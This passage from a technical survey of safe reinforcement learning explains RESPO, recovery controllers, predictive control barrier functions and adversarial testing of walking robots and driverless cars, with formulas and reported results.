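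Ganai and colleagues define the "safest" policy as the one with the lowest expected sum of violations, which need not be the one least likely to fail. Suppose one action has a 10% chance of a violation of size 30, and another leads to a certain violation of size 2. The expected violations are 3 and 2, so the "safest" policy takes the second action, and $\phi^*$ is 1 even though the first action has only a 10% chance of a violation. Minimising the expected sum is sensible for a height limit. If any violation destroys the robot, the designer should count all violations equally and end the run at the first one. The sum then measures the probability of failure, except that discounting makes later failures count for less.

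A network $p(s)$ learns to approximate $\phi^*$ from the target $\max\{\mathbb{1}_{s \text{ is a failure}},\, \gamma\, p(s')\}$. The discount $\gamma$ makes learning converge but lowers the estimates. If failure is certain but 100 steps away, the exact solution at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 0.37 instead of 1. The discounted safety value is optimistic in the same way.

The policy minimises the average over starting states of

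$$\big[-V^\pi(s) + \lambda\, C^\pi(s)\big]\big(1-p(s)\big) + C^\pi(s)\,p(s)$$

while training raises the multiplier $\lambda$, a single number for all states. Relative to the reward, violations have a weight of $\lambda + p/(1-p)$. With $\lambda = 5$, this is 5 for a state with no risk, 6 at a risk of 50% and 14 at a risk of 90%.

In systems without randomness, this blend prevents the runaway multiplier, because each update to $\lambda$ is proportional to $C^\pi(s)(1-p(s))$, which is zero in a state where failure is certain. Ganai and colleagues gave Feasible Actor-Critic a budget of zero in their Safety Gym tests, and its average multiplier quickly grew to as much as nine times RESPO's. The Feasible Actor-Critic agents had few violations but earned little reward.

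With random disturbances, this solves the problem only partly. The sum $C^\pi$ is never negative, so with accurate estimates the multiplier never decreases. If a state carries a 10% risk that no policy can remove, the multiplier increases each time the agent visits it. RESPO therefore also needs a cap on the multiplier.

A zero budget also causes a problem inside the feasible region. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) points out that approximation errors make it hard for a learned sum of non-negative costs to be exactly zero, so very few policies appear to satisfy the constraint. Constraining the worst violation instead avoids this problem, because its value is clearly negative for a policy that keeps the agent well away from danger.

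### The order of learning rates

RESPO trains the reward and cost critics fastest, followed by the policy, then the failure probability $p$, and finally the multiplier.

If $p$ learned faster than the policy, it would describe the current policy instead of the safest one. Early in training, the agent fails from almost every state, so $p$ would be close to 1 in nearly all of them and the agent would stop pursuing reward. If $p$ learned too slowly, the multiplier would keep rising because of infeasible states that $p$ had not yet identified. When Ganai and colleagues made $p$ learn ten times faster or slower, the reward fell by about half, and at a hundred times faster or slower it fell to almost nothing.

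With this order, they prove that training converges to a locally optimal policy with probability one. The theorem covers finitely many states and actions, and each learning rate must eventually become negligible compared with the next faster one. In the experiments, the rates started at 0.001 for the critics, 0.0003 for the policy, 0.0001 for $p$ and 0.00005 for the multiplier, and all declined linearly to zero. The theorem does not strictly apply to them because each rate stayed only two to three times slower than the one before.

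### The re-entry result

RESPO's main advantage over RCRL outside the region is a proposition about returning to it. It has three conditions:

- The system is deterministic.
- From the agent's present state, some policy reaches the feasible region in finitely many steps.
- The discount factor is close enough to 1.

The optimal policy for RESPO's objective then also reaches the region in finitely many steps, with the lowest possible discounted sum of violations.

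The proof compares the cost of returning with the cost of staying outside. Suppose a return takes $n$ steps, and no violation is larger than $c_{\max}$. Returning then costs at most $n\,c_{\max}$, whatever the discount factor. An agent that never returns has a violation of at least $c_{\min}$ at least once every $w$ steps, so its cost is at least

$$c_{\min}\,\frac{\gamma^w}{1-\gamma^w}$$

This grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Above some discount factor, staying outside must therefore cost more than returning.

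How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on the problem. If returning carries a penalty of 10 and staying outside means a violation of 1 at every step, the agent returns when $10 < 1/(1-\gamma)$, so the discount factor must be above 0.9. At 0.99, the agent accepts a penalty of up to 100 for returning. If staying outside instead causes a violation of 1 only every hundredth step, the agent accepts a penalty of 10 only if the discount factor is above about 0.999. A designer who doesn't know the penalty for returning can't tell whether a given discount factor is high enough.

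The proof also requires a smallest violation $c_{\min}$ above zero and a longest gap $w$ between violations. Both exist if the system has finitely many states, but they may not exist for a real robot, whose position is continuous. Suppose an agent can halve its violation at every step without ever eliminating it, giving violations of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Their discounted sum is less than 2 for every discount factor, so the agent will never choose a path back to the feasible region whose discounted violations sum to 10. The agent therefore stays outside, though this may do no harm in practice because the remaining violation soon becomes tiny.

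The result applies to the optimal policy, but training is only known to find a local optimum. A trained agent may therefore stay outside the feasible region even when all three conditions hold.

### Results in simulation

Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with seven other safe learning methods on six simulated tasks from the Safety Gym, Safety PyBullet and Safety MuJoCo test suites. They trained each method five times per task.

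| Task | Main limits | RESPO compared with the other safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| CarGoal (Safety Gym) | Hazard zones and fragile objects | Highest reward, with an acceptable number of violations |
| PointButton (Safety Gym) | Moving objects, hazard zones and wrong buttons | Slightly less reward than RCRL, which had over three times as many violations |
| DroneCircle (PyBullet) | Two boundaries | Less reward than a budget-based method, but far fewer violations |
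| BallRun (PyBullet) | A speed limit and boundaries | Among the highest rewards, with almost no violations |
| HalfCheetah (MuJoCo) | A line behind the runner | Highest reward, with no violations |
| Reacher (MuJoCo) | A forbidden area for the arm | Good reward, with the second-fewest violations |

RCRL tended towards extremes, with high reward and many violations on some tasks and little of either on others.

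Two ablations show that RESPO needs both its learned failure probability and its sum of violations. When Ganai and colleagues kept the failure probability but replaced the sum with the worst violation, rewards stayed fairly high but violations became very frequent. When they used the sum with a budget of zero and no failure probability, the agent committed few violations but earned almost no reward.

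These comparisons measure safety by accumulated cost, which is what RESPO minimises. Ranking the methods by their largest single violation might give a different order. The comparisons also combine time spent inside the feasible region with time spent outside it, so only the double integrator test isolates the agent's return to the region.

A further test shows what an agent can do when it can't respect all its limits at once. Two drones had to pass through a tunnel one at a time, avoiding the walls, staying more than 0.5 metres apart and, if possible, staying within 0.8 metres of each other to communicate. Ganai and colleagues gave each of the two hard limits its own failure probability and nested them so that avoiding the walls took priority. The drones trained with RESPO briefly broke the distance limits but never touched a wall. Drones trained with three other methods, which didn't rank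 the limits, hit the wall.

### A disturbance that keeps pushing

The re-entry result does not cover an agent that the wind keeps pushing while it tries to return. Suppose a drone is 3 metres outside its zone and can fly back at 1 metre per step. In still air, its violations are 3, 2 and 1 metres, a total of 6. A steady headwind of half a metre per step raises the total to 10.5, and a headwind of 1 metre per step holds the drone at 3 metres forever. The result requires that a way back exists, and a strong enough wind can remove one that exists in still air.

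Random gusts and a hostile opponent can also require opposite decisions. Suppose each attempt by the rover to leave the hot area still costs 5, but gusts blow it back in 99 attempts out of 100. At $\gamma = 0.99$, trying until it succeeds has an expected cost of about 251, compared with 400 for staying put, so the rover should keep trying. If an opponent controls the gusts and blocks every attempt, trying forever costs 500. A RESPO agent that learned with random gusts would keep trying and do worse than an RCRL agent that never moves.

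RESPO's experiments include randomness but no such opponent. In DroneCircle, for instance, the researchers added 5% random noise to each step. Ganai and colleagues' 2024 survey accordingly lists RESPO as a method for random dynamics and RCRL as one for systems without disturbances.

A natural extension would include the worst disturbance in the sum:

$$J(s) = c(s) + \gamma \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}} J\big(f(s,u,d)\big)$$

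If some policy can return within $n$ steps against every disturbance in $\mathcal{D}$ and then stay safe, $J(s)$ is at most $n\,c_{\max}$. If $1/(1-\gamma) > n\,c_{\max}$, an agent that achieves $J(s)$ can't have a violation of 1 at every step forever. Achieving $J(s)$ limits the total violation but doesn't guarantee that the agent returns to the robust safe set, because a disturbance could hold it outside the set in states where it breaks no limit.

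Didier and Zeilinger (2025), in *A multiobjective approach to robust predictive control barrier functions for discrete-time systems*, prove that a controller that plans with a known model brings a system back within its limits while disturbances continue. The result applies whether the system started outside those limits or was pushed out by an unexpectedly large disturbance, provided that disturbances stay within the assumed set from then on.

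At each step, the controller plans $N$ steps ahead for an imaginary copy of the system that no disturbance affects. A second, simpler controller keeps the real system within a fixed distance of this copy. The plan must respect limits that are tighter by this distance, so that the real system respects the original ones. Where this is impossible, the controller uses slack and computes the smallest total

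$$S(x) = \min\Big\{\alpha_f\,\xi_N + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \lVert \xi_i \rVert\Big\}$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the slack at step $i$ of the plan, $\xi_N$ measures how far the plan ends from a known safe set, and $\alpha_f$ is a weight.

Suppose the planned slacks are 3, 2 and 1, followed by zeros, for a total of 6. After one step, the rest of the plan is still valid, because the disturbance has not pushed the real system too far from the copy. The remaining slacks add up to 3, so the total for a new plan is at most 3. Didier and Zeilinger prove that the total keeps falling towards zero, so the system converges to a set it can then stay in under all the assumed disturbances. The designer can slow the fall to leave more room for the task. If only half of the decrease is required, the next total in this example can be as high as 4.5.

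The total has no discount factor, so there is no threshold for the designer to guess. But the designer must know the model and the disturbance set, and must have a final safe set and a controller that keeps the system close to its plan. The system must also start close enough for the plan to reach the region around the final safe set. The theorem guarantees convergence, but not in finite time, so the system may approach the set without ever entering it. Didier and Zeilinger demonstrated the method in simulation on a spacecraft approaching a target orbit and a car changing lanes.

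Learned policies do not yet reflect this result. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), which trains agents from recorded data, still minimises the worst future violation in infeasible states. Its definition of the feasible region does not include adversarial disturbances, and its objective can also give staying outside the region the same score as returning to it.

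## Recovery controllers that bring the agent back

An objective such as RESPO's specifies what an agent should minimise outside the feasible region, but the designer still has to decide when a recovery controller takes over, where it steers the agent and how it learns. Most designs called "recovery" act before the agent breaks a limit, when it has left the states its task policy can handle but another policy could still keep it safe. Predictive control barrier functions, described below, also cover an agent that has already broken a limit.

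### Early designs

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, gave one agent two policies. The task policy pursues reward and ignores safety. A critic estimates the risk of each action it proposes:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 in a failure state and 0 otherwise. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy takes over from the task policy and chooses the action with the lowest estimated risk. The recovery policy does not aim for a particular state, and the task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an acceptable action.

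Because risk is discounted, the threshold determines how many steps before a collision the recovery policy takes over. A collision that is certain to happen $k$ steps from now has a risk of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$. In a maze task, the discount factor was 0.5 and the threshold 0.15. The risk of such a collision is 0.125 three steps ahead and 0.25 two steps ahead, so the recovery policy takes over only two steps before it. A higher discount factor makes the recovery policy take over earlier, but if it is too high, the critic can no longer separate safe states from dangerous ones.

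The critic and the recovery policy need examples of failure before the task policy starts to learn. For the navigation tasks, the researchers steered the agent into the nearest obstacle. For the task of pulling one block out of a group with a robot arm, they added noise to the arm's movements near the blocks. They collected 20,000 steps for this task, 363 of them failures, though 1,000 steps were enough for good results.

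When the recovery policy overrides an action, the program stores the outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it, so the task policy can learn which actions lead to an intervention. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the block task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues found that Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in six simulated tasks. It achieved three times as many on a real surgical robot arm, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles, using only camera images. Each method had just three runs on the arm.

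The researchers also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. They tested one version that learns recovery actions directly and another that plans them with a learned model.

| Task | Violations during recovery, direct version | Violations during recovery, planning version |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Pulling out a block | 95% | 98% |
| Pulling out a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
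| Maze with camera images | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot arm | 0% | Not tested |

In the first two tasks, the critic usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't avert it or took over too late. On the surgical arm, the critic failed to detect the danger every time. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the critic to call a human supervisor where recovery is hard to learn, and they leave formal guarantees to future work. The adversarially trained safety filters described earlier replace the critic's estimate of ordinary risk with a worst-case safety value.

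*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) uses a recovery policy that steers the system toward resting states, such as a robot standing upright or a drone hovering. The designer chooses these states and builds a simple controller that holds the system near them. Before each action, the method simulates one step of the learned policy, followed by up to $N$ steps of the recovery policy. If the simulated system gets close enough to a resting state without failing, the learned policy's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the recovery policy acts.

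The method assumes an exact model and no disturbances, which makes the safety proof short. Suppose the recovery policy can bring the system to rest from its current state. The method checks whether this would still be true after the learned policy's next action. If so, the learned policy acts. If not, the recovery policy takes the next step of a route that leads to rest. A system that starts near a resting state therefore never fails, however bad the learned policy is. But a push can move the system to a state from which the recovery policy cannot bring it to rest. The method still runs the recovery policy there, but without any guarantee.

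Bastani tested this on a simulated cart that had to roll to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. In 200-step runs, the length used in training, the learned policy stayed safe without the shield and travelled farther than with it. In 1,000-step runs, the learned policy alone kept the pole within the limit almost none of the time, while the shielded version always kept it there. With the shield but no recovery policy, the cart barely moved because it could not leave the region around its resting states.

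*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) reviews the later versions of model predictive shielding. The dynamic version needs a known, deterministic model, and a robust version relies on heuristics that break the guarantee. A statistical version simulates many random disturbances from a known distribution. To be 99% confident that the risk at a step is below one in 10,000, it needs about 46,000 simulations, all of them safe. If the risk were one in 10,000, the chance of that happening would be $0.9999^{46{,}000}$, or about 1%. The gameplay filter described earlier runs a similar check against a learned adversary.

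### Returning to a precomputed safe region

Goodall and Belardinelli replace the repeated simulations with a calculation. Their method learns how the system moves with *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that give each prediction an error range, which widens farther from past data.

For each proposed action, the program predicts the next state and its uncertainty. It then predicts up to $N$ further steps under a backup policy, and each prediction starts from the uncertain result of the one before. The result is a series of ellipsoids

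$$\mathcal{E}_t = \{x : (x-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1}(x-\mu_t) \le z^2\}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the predicted state, $\Sigma_t$ describes the uncertainty and $z$ sets the width. The action goes ahead if every ellipsoid lies within the limits and the last one lies inside an *invariant set*, a region around a resting state that the backup policy never leaves under the assumed disturbances. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

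The backup policy is a simple linear controller that the designer computes in advance, along with its invariant set. Only the task policy learns. It trains without a shield in the statistical model, where mistakes do no harm, and acts on the real system only through the shield.

The guarantee comes from adding up the risks allowed at each check. On a simulated one-legged hopper, each check allowed a risk of one in 10,000, so the total risk over 1,000 steps is at most 10%, and the probability of staying safe is at least 90%. The theorem assumes that the system starts in the invariant set, that the error ranges are correct and that the predicted states follow a normal distribution.

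The calculation also makes the ellipsoids too small, because it takes their width $z$ from the normal distribution of a single variable. For a cart and pole with four state variables, an ellipsoid meant to contain 99.99% of outcomes contains only about 99.2%. The risk of crossing any one straight boundary at a given step is still at most one in 10,000, but a check covers several boundaries and many steps, so its total risk can be higher than the theorem allows. Wider ellipsoids would correct this but would make the shield intervene more often.

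Goodall and Belardinelli tested whether the predictions were normally distributed. The cart and pole predictions mostly passed, but on an obstacle course, 13 of 21 predicted steps failed. With 5,000 samples per step, even small deviations from normality can make a step fail the test, so the effect on safety may be minor.

They compared the method with two versions of model predictive shielding and two budget-based learning methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, on ten simulated tasks. The table shows the average reward at the end of training for four of the tasks. All three shields had a safety probability of 100%, and the brackets show the safety probability for the budget-based methods.

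| Task | Gaussian process shield | Model predictive shielding | Dynamic version | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Moving cart with a pole | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Harder obstacle course | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

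The methods did not have the same information. The two older shields had an exact model and faced no disturbances, while the budget-based methods had no backup policy. The table also leaves out early training, when the new shield allowed some violations because its error ranges were not yet accurate.

The hopper stayed perfectly safe but didn't perform its task. The backup policy's invariant set was too small for hopping, so the shield intervened at every step. The hopper therefore earned the full reward for staying up, but the learned policy never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends critically on the backup policy and the size of its invariant set.

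This dependence also limits the claim that the method works for unknown systems, because the designer must already know a good deal about how the system moves to compute a region that the backup policy never leaves. The check is also too slow to catch a falling pole. For the cart and pole, it took 6.5 seconds with a horizon of 100 steps, compared with 116 seconds for 5,000 random samples.

### Editing a driving policy only where it can return

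A self-driving car may already have a neural network that drives well in most situations. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li leave this policy unchanged and add corrections only in the *recoverable set*. From the states in this set, the car can still return safely to the *policy's feasible set*, where the original policy keeps it safe forever.

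The recovery controller aims for the policy's feasible set, by the fastest safe route. Guan and Li give each state the value $G(s) = \beta^{T(s)}$, where $T(s)$ is the smallest number of steps in which the car can safely return, and $\beta$ is a discount factor below 1. If no safe return exists, $G$ is zero. This value satisfies

$$G(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{in the policy's feasible set} \\ 0 & \text{in a failure state} \\ \beta \max_a G\big(f(s,a)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

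With $\beta = 0.99$, a state 10 steps from safety has a value of 0.904, and a state 11 steps away has a value of 0.895. An action that raises $G$ therefore brings the car closer to safety.

The edited policy is $\pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s)$, where $\pi$ is the original policy, $\delta$ is a learned correction and $g$ is a gate that is either 0 or 1. A network $F$ estimates whether the original policy is safe from the current state. It learns from simulated drives, with every state on a drive without a failure labeled 1 and every state leading up to a failure labeled 0. The gate opens when $F$ falls below 0.3 and the estimated $G$ is at least 0.1, and it closes when $F$ rises above 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 keeps the gate from switching back and forth, as it could near a single threshold.

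For exact values, Guan and Li prove that the car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in one of the two sets. This condition concerns where a disturbance takes the car, so the theorem does not establish how strong a gust or how slippery a road the car can withstand. Repeated disturbances could also keep the car in the recoverable set indefinitely, so that it remains safe but never returns to its original policy.

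Some states are in neither set even though another policy could handle them. Guan and Li illustrate this with a motorway that has a slip road and a construction zone. The original policy can keep the car centred on the main road, but it steers away from the centre line everywhere else. From some positions on the slip road, a suitable policy could avoid crashing forever but could not reach the region that the original policy can handle. The gate stays closed there, and the original policy drives on towards a failure, although a fallback policy that only tried to avoid crashing could save the car.

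In one test scenario from recorded traffic, corrections totalling 2.1 seconds prevented a collision. The car was slowing for a red light when another vehicle entered its path from the side. Under the original policy, the car kept braking and collided after 14.1 seconds. The edited policy intervened three times and sped the car up so that it passed ahead of the other vehicle. Removing either of the first two corrections led to a crash. Without the third, the smallest gap between the vehicles shrank from 53 to 45 centimetres.

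Guan and Li then ran 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs. The original policy crashed or left the road in 244 of them. For comparison, they retrained the whole network on the same unsafe scenarios using ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired (of 244) | Safe scenarios kept safe (of 1,464) | Unsafe scenarios afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1,464 | 244 |
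| Edited | 117 | 1,451 | 140 |
| Retrained | 111 | 871 | 726 |

Retraining repaired almost as many scenarios as editing did, but it made 593 others unsafe. The restriction to recoverable states therefore accounts for most of the edited policy's advantage.

The edited policy still failed in 127 of the 244 difficult scenarios. The gate opened in about 202 of them, and the car failed despite the correction in about 85, some of which may have been beyond saving by the time the gate opened. In the other 42 or so failures, the gate never opened. The test used recorded traffic situations and did not include pushes or sudden changes in grip.

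### Returning with the least violation

Wabersich and Zeilinger designed predictive control barrier functions for systems that can recover after breaking a limit. They start from a filter that plans $N$ steps ahead. Every planned state must stay within the limits, and the last one must lie in a known safe set. If a gust pushes the system into a state where no such plan exists, the filter cannot produce an action. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) notes that the system may also start in such a state.

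Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter makes two calculations at each step:

1. It finds the plan with the smallest total violation and records how much slack this plan needs at each step.
2. Among the plans that need no more slack than this, it chooses the one whose first action is closest to the task policy's action.

The first calculation doesn't depend on the task policy's action, so it can run while the task policy is still computing that action. The recovery controller needs no training, but it needs a model of the system.

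Slack alone does not ensure that the agent returns, because the total violation may not fall. Suppose a position must stay below 10, and the best plan reaches 11 two steps from now. One step later, the plan still includes that violation of 1, so the total has not fallen. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore make the limits stricter for later steps of the plan. If the limit tightens by 0.1 per step, a position of 11 counts as a violation of 1.2 when it is two steps ahead, 1.1 when it is one step ahead and 1.0 when the agent reaches it, so the total falls as the agent follows the plan.

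A barrier function for the last planned state ensures that the program can always extend the plan by one step without undoing this progress. The system therefore converges to the states where the total violation is zero, if it starts close enough and nothing disturbs it further. Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated the method on a simple two-variable system and a simulated vehicle. For complex systems, they suggest training a neural network to approximate the total violation, because the first calculation may take too long.

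### Why an agent can return where safety is not guaranteed

Oh and colleagues seem to contradict this result. They acknowledge that a barrier function can also draw a system toward its region from outside, but consider this less significant when the region is the whole robust safe set, because no policy can guarantee safety outside that set against every allowed disturbance.

Both statements hold for the double integrator from earlier, with a position limit of 2 and a disturbance bound of 0.5. No policy can guarantee that it respects the limit from position 1 with a speed of 1.2, because the worst disturbance carries the integrator to 2.44. Once the integrator has stopped there, full control towards the centre exceeds the worst disturbance by 0.5, so it returns to position 2 within about 1.3 seconds, slow enough to be inside the robust safe set. If there were a wall at position 2, this return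 would be impossible.

Oh and colleagues rule out a guarantee that the system will never violate its constraints. Wabersich and Zeilinger guarantee only that it will return, and they allow violations on the way. They also assume no further disturbances after the one that pushed the system out. Didier and Zeilinger allow for continuing disturbances in the robust version described earlier, but also permit violations during the return. Their plan can use only part of the available control, because a second controller needs the rest to counteract the disturbances. The region the system returns to may therefore be much smaller than the robust safe set, so a system outside that region may still be able to avoid failure altogether.

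These theorems guarantee convergence but don't limit how long it takes. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) gives a time limit for systems whose equations contain unknown constants. In a simulation that started outside the safe set, a controller that estimated the constants and kept a margin for its errors brought the system back in 0.53 seconds, within the guaranteed 2.32 seconds, and kept it inside. Without the margin, the system re-entered the set after 0.71 seconds, which a test that recorded only the first re-entry would have counted as a successful recovery, but it soon left again and ended farther outside than it had started.

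### States that training never reached

Recovery policies learn from the states that occur in training, and a strong push can take the agent outside them. A shove can spin a pole faster than it spun in any training run, or turn a car sideways when it always faced along the road in training. Bastani's recovery policy trains from states that the learned policy reached, and for the cart and pole, the learned policy's own runs began with every state variable within 0.05 of zero. Recovery RL learns from staged collisions and the agent's own experience, and Guan and Li's corrections come from scenarios in which the original policy drove unsafely.

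In an unfamiliar state, the signal that triggers recovery may be as unreliable as the recovery policy itself. If Guan and Li's network $F$ wrongly classifies a skidding car as safe, recovery is not triggered. Bastani's simulation would show that the recovery policy fails from such a state, but it would not provide another policy. The Gaussian process shield has an advantage in unfamiliar states because its error ranges widen far from past data, which triggers the backup policy. However, the backup policy is not guaranteed to return the agent from there to its invariant set.

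A designer can add strong pushes to the simulator and start recovery training from the resulting states. Some of these states will be impossible to recover from, and as in Feasibility-Guided Exploration, a failed attempt does not prove that a state is one of them.

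## Opponents who deliberately cause failures

Unlike wind, a person who wants a robot to fail watches how it reacts and adapts. Someone who finds a weakness can use it repeatedly and tell others about it. Some opponents interfere with the robot's sensors instead of pushing it. A person can also exceed the disturbance bound the designer assumed, for example by pulling with 100 newtons when the designer planned for 50.

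In January 2026, a man attacked a Waymo driverless taxi carrying three passengers in San Francisco. He punched at the windows during the six-minute attack, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. The car's software keeps it from moving when a person is too close, so it drove off only after he had stepped away. If the failure set contains only collisions, the car stayed safe throughout. Standing still was a good fallback policy for that failure set, but the attacker used it to trap the passengers.

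Such weaknesses can last for years. Connecticut Public (2023) reported that protesters in San Francisco were disabling driverless cars with traffic cones. More than three years later, a man in Denver was immobilising Waymo cars with cones, and the company attributed at least 30 incidents to him, according to Cuthbertson in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*.

### Searching for a walking robot's weaknesses

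Engineers often test walking robots with random pushes. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared such tests with a learned adversary. In simulation, a four-legged ANYmal robot walked on flat ground while forces of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis pushed its body. Four standard tests, including full-strength pushes in random directions every two seconds, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary, under the same force limit, made the robot fall every time.

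If an agent completes 1,000 trials with random pushes and never falls, its failure rate is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence, but only for pushes drawn from the same distribution.

Shi and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to make the robot fall. Each had five minutes and could push the robot and change its walking commands with joysticks. Only three succeeded. A short test by human experts can therefore miss a serious weakness. It is also weak evidence of what real opponents could do, since they may have much longer than five minutes.

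A controller proven in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in tunnels and caves, was harder to defeat. The adversary could slightly alter the robot's walking commands and its estimate of its own orientation. When the orientation errors could reach 3 degrees, about the largest the researchers measured in normal indoor walking, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and in reality. It stayed up when the errors were limited to 2 degrees. In simulation, where the adversary could also push the feet lightly, it never succeeded by disturbing only the commands, the orientation estimate or the feet, but it succeeded with any two of them. Tests that vary one factor at a time would therefore not have revealed the danger.

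The researchers then retrained this controller with the adversary present in 5% of the simulated runs. New adversaries could not make the retrained robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and the robot followed commands about as well as before. Retraining can still leave a controller vulnerable to attacks that were missing from its training. When Shi and colleagues retrained the simpler controller against an adversary that could push sideways in only one direction, a new adversary defeated it mainly with pushes in the other direction.

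An adversary rewarded for lowering the robot's walking score made the robot walk badly but didn't make it fall. A safety test therefore needs an adversary rewarded for causing the failure itself, which in this case is a fall.

### Why a cost budget fails against a new opponent

The expected cost of a policy $\pi$ depends on the opponent's policy $\mu$, so it should be written $J_C(\pi,\mu)$. Training with a budget $\kappa$ ensures at best that

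$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \text{training}}\big[J_C(\pi,\mu)\big] \le \kappa$$

*Turning Safety into Competence* points out that a policy may stay within its budget against the training opponents but exceed it against a new one.

Suppose a delivery robot collides with 80% of the people who step into its path and with nobody else. If one person steps into its path on 10% of training trips, it averages 0.08 collisions per trip, within a budget of 0.1. An opponent who steps into its path on every trip raises the average to 0.8, eight times the budget, although the robot's policy hasn't changed.

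Maximising reward makes this worse by using up any spare budget. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that if breaking the limit would earn more reward, the best policy uses its entire budget. Their result allows the agent to choose at random between policies. Suppose the delivery robot also has a faster, reckless policy that causes 0.5 collisions per trip. Using it on about 4.8% of trips earns more reward and raises the average from 0.08 collisions per trip to the budget of 0.1. Any opponent slightly worse than the training average then pushes the robot over budget.

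An agent that satisfies a budget of zero may still fail against an opponent with a new strategy, because the budget only requires that failure have zero probability against the training opponents.

### Modelling the opponent as a policy

Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, require the agent to meet its budget against the worst opponent. They give the example of a car that is merging into a busy lane. Other drivers may block it if it merges aggressively and speed up to shut it out if it hesitates, so a model of random traffic is not enough. Their method, RHC-UCRL, looks for a policy that solves

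$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\mu}\, J_r(\pi,\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\mu}\, J_u(\pi,\mu) \ge b$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward, $J_u$ is the expected total of a safety score, and $b$ is the lowest acceptable total.

The opponent who reduces reward the most may not be the one who reduces safety the most. A driver who blocks the lane from the start delays a merging car the most, but one who closes the gap at the last moment is more dangerous. The usual Lagrange multiplier method adds reward and safety together and trains against the opponent who is worst for the sum, who may be neither of these drivers. RHC-UCRL instead subtracts a penalty, $\lambda \max\{0,\, b - J_u\}$, where $\lambda$ is large and fixed. The penalty is zero when the safety score $J_u$ is at least $b$.

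Each episode of learning has four steps:

1. The program fits a model of how the state changes, with an error range for each prediction.
2. It chooses the agent's policy with the best penalised score against the worst opponent, assuming the most favourable dynamics within the error range.
3. It chooses the opponent's policy that lowers this score most, assuming the least favourable dynamics.
4. It runs the two policies against each other and adds the results to its data.

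The optimism in step 2 makes the agent try actions whose effects are uncertain, and the resulting data narrow the error range.

Ganguly and colleagues bound two totals over $T$ episodes. The *regret* is the difference between the worst-case reward of the best safe policy and that of the policies actually used. The total violation is

$$V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\{0,\; b - J_u(\pi_t,\mu_t)\}$$

so a very safe episode cannot offset an unsafe one. With high probability, both totals grow more slowly than $T$ if the dynamics are easy enough to learn, which means that the averages per episode approach zero. The theorem has these assumptions:

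- Small changes in the state or the actions have limited effects on the next state, the reward and the safety score.
- Both players' policies also respond smoothly to changes in the state.
- Random noise is independent from step to step and rarely large.
- The true dynamics stay within the model's error range with high probability.
- Every episode starts in the same state and lasts $H$ steps.

The violation bound is weaker than the original constraint because it counts violations that occur against $\mu_t$, the opponent the program chose for that episode, and a person may play differently. Like any bound on expected cost, it also allows a crash in a single run.

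The bounds contain a factor $C^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $C$ is a constant greater than 1 that grows with the sensitivity of the dynamics and the policies. For $C = 2$ and $H = 50$, which is one second for many robots, this factor is about $10^{15}$. The violation in such an episode cannot exceed 50, because the safety score is at most 1 per step, so the bounds become informative only after an impractical number of episodes.

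Progress is also slow because the penalty $\lambda$ has to grow with $T$. A larger penalty tightens the bound on violations but loosens the one on regret. If $\lambda = T^{1/4}$ and the dynamics are easy to learn, both bounds grow roughly as $T^{3/4}$, and halving the average violation takes 16 times as many episodes.

In simulations of a pendulum and a cart with a pole, RHC-UCRL kept the cost within its limit against a learned adversary. An earlier version without a safety constraint exceeded the limit on both tasks, earning more reward on the pendulum and slightly less on the cart. Ganguly and colleagues compared RHC-UCRL only with this earlier version, and they set the penalty by hand.

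### Learning to compete with a safety filter

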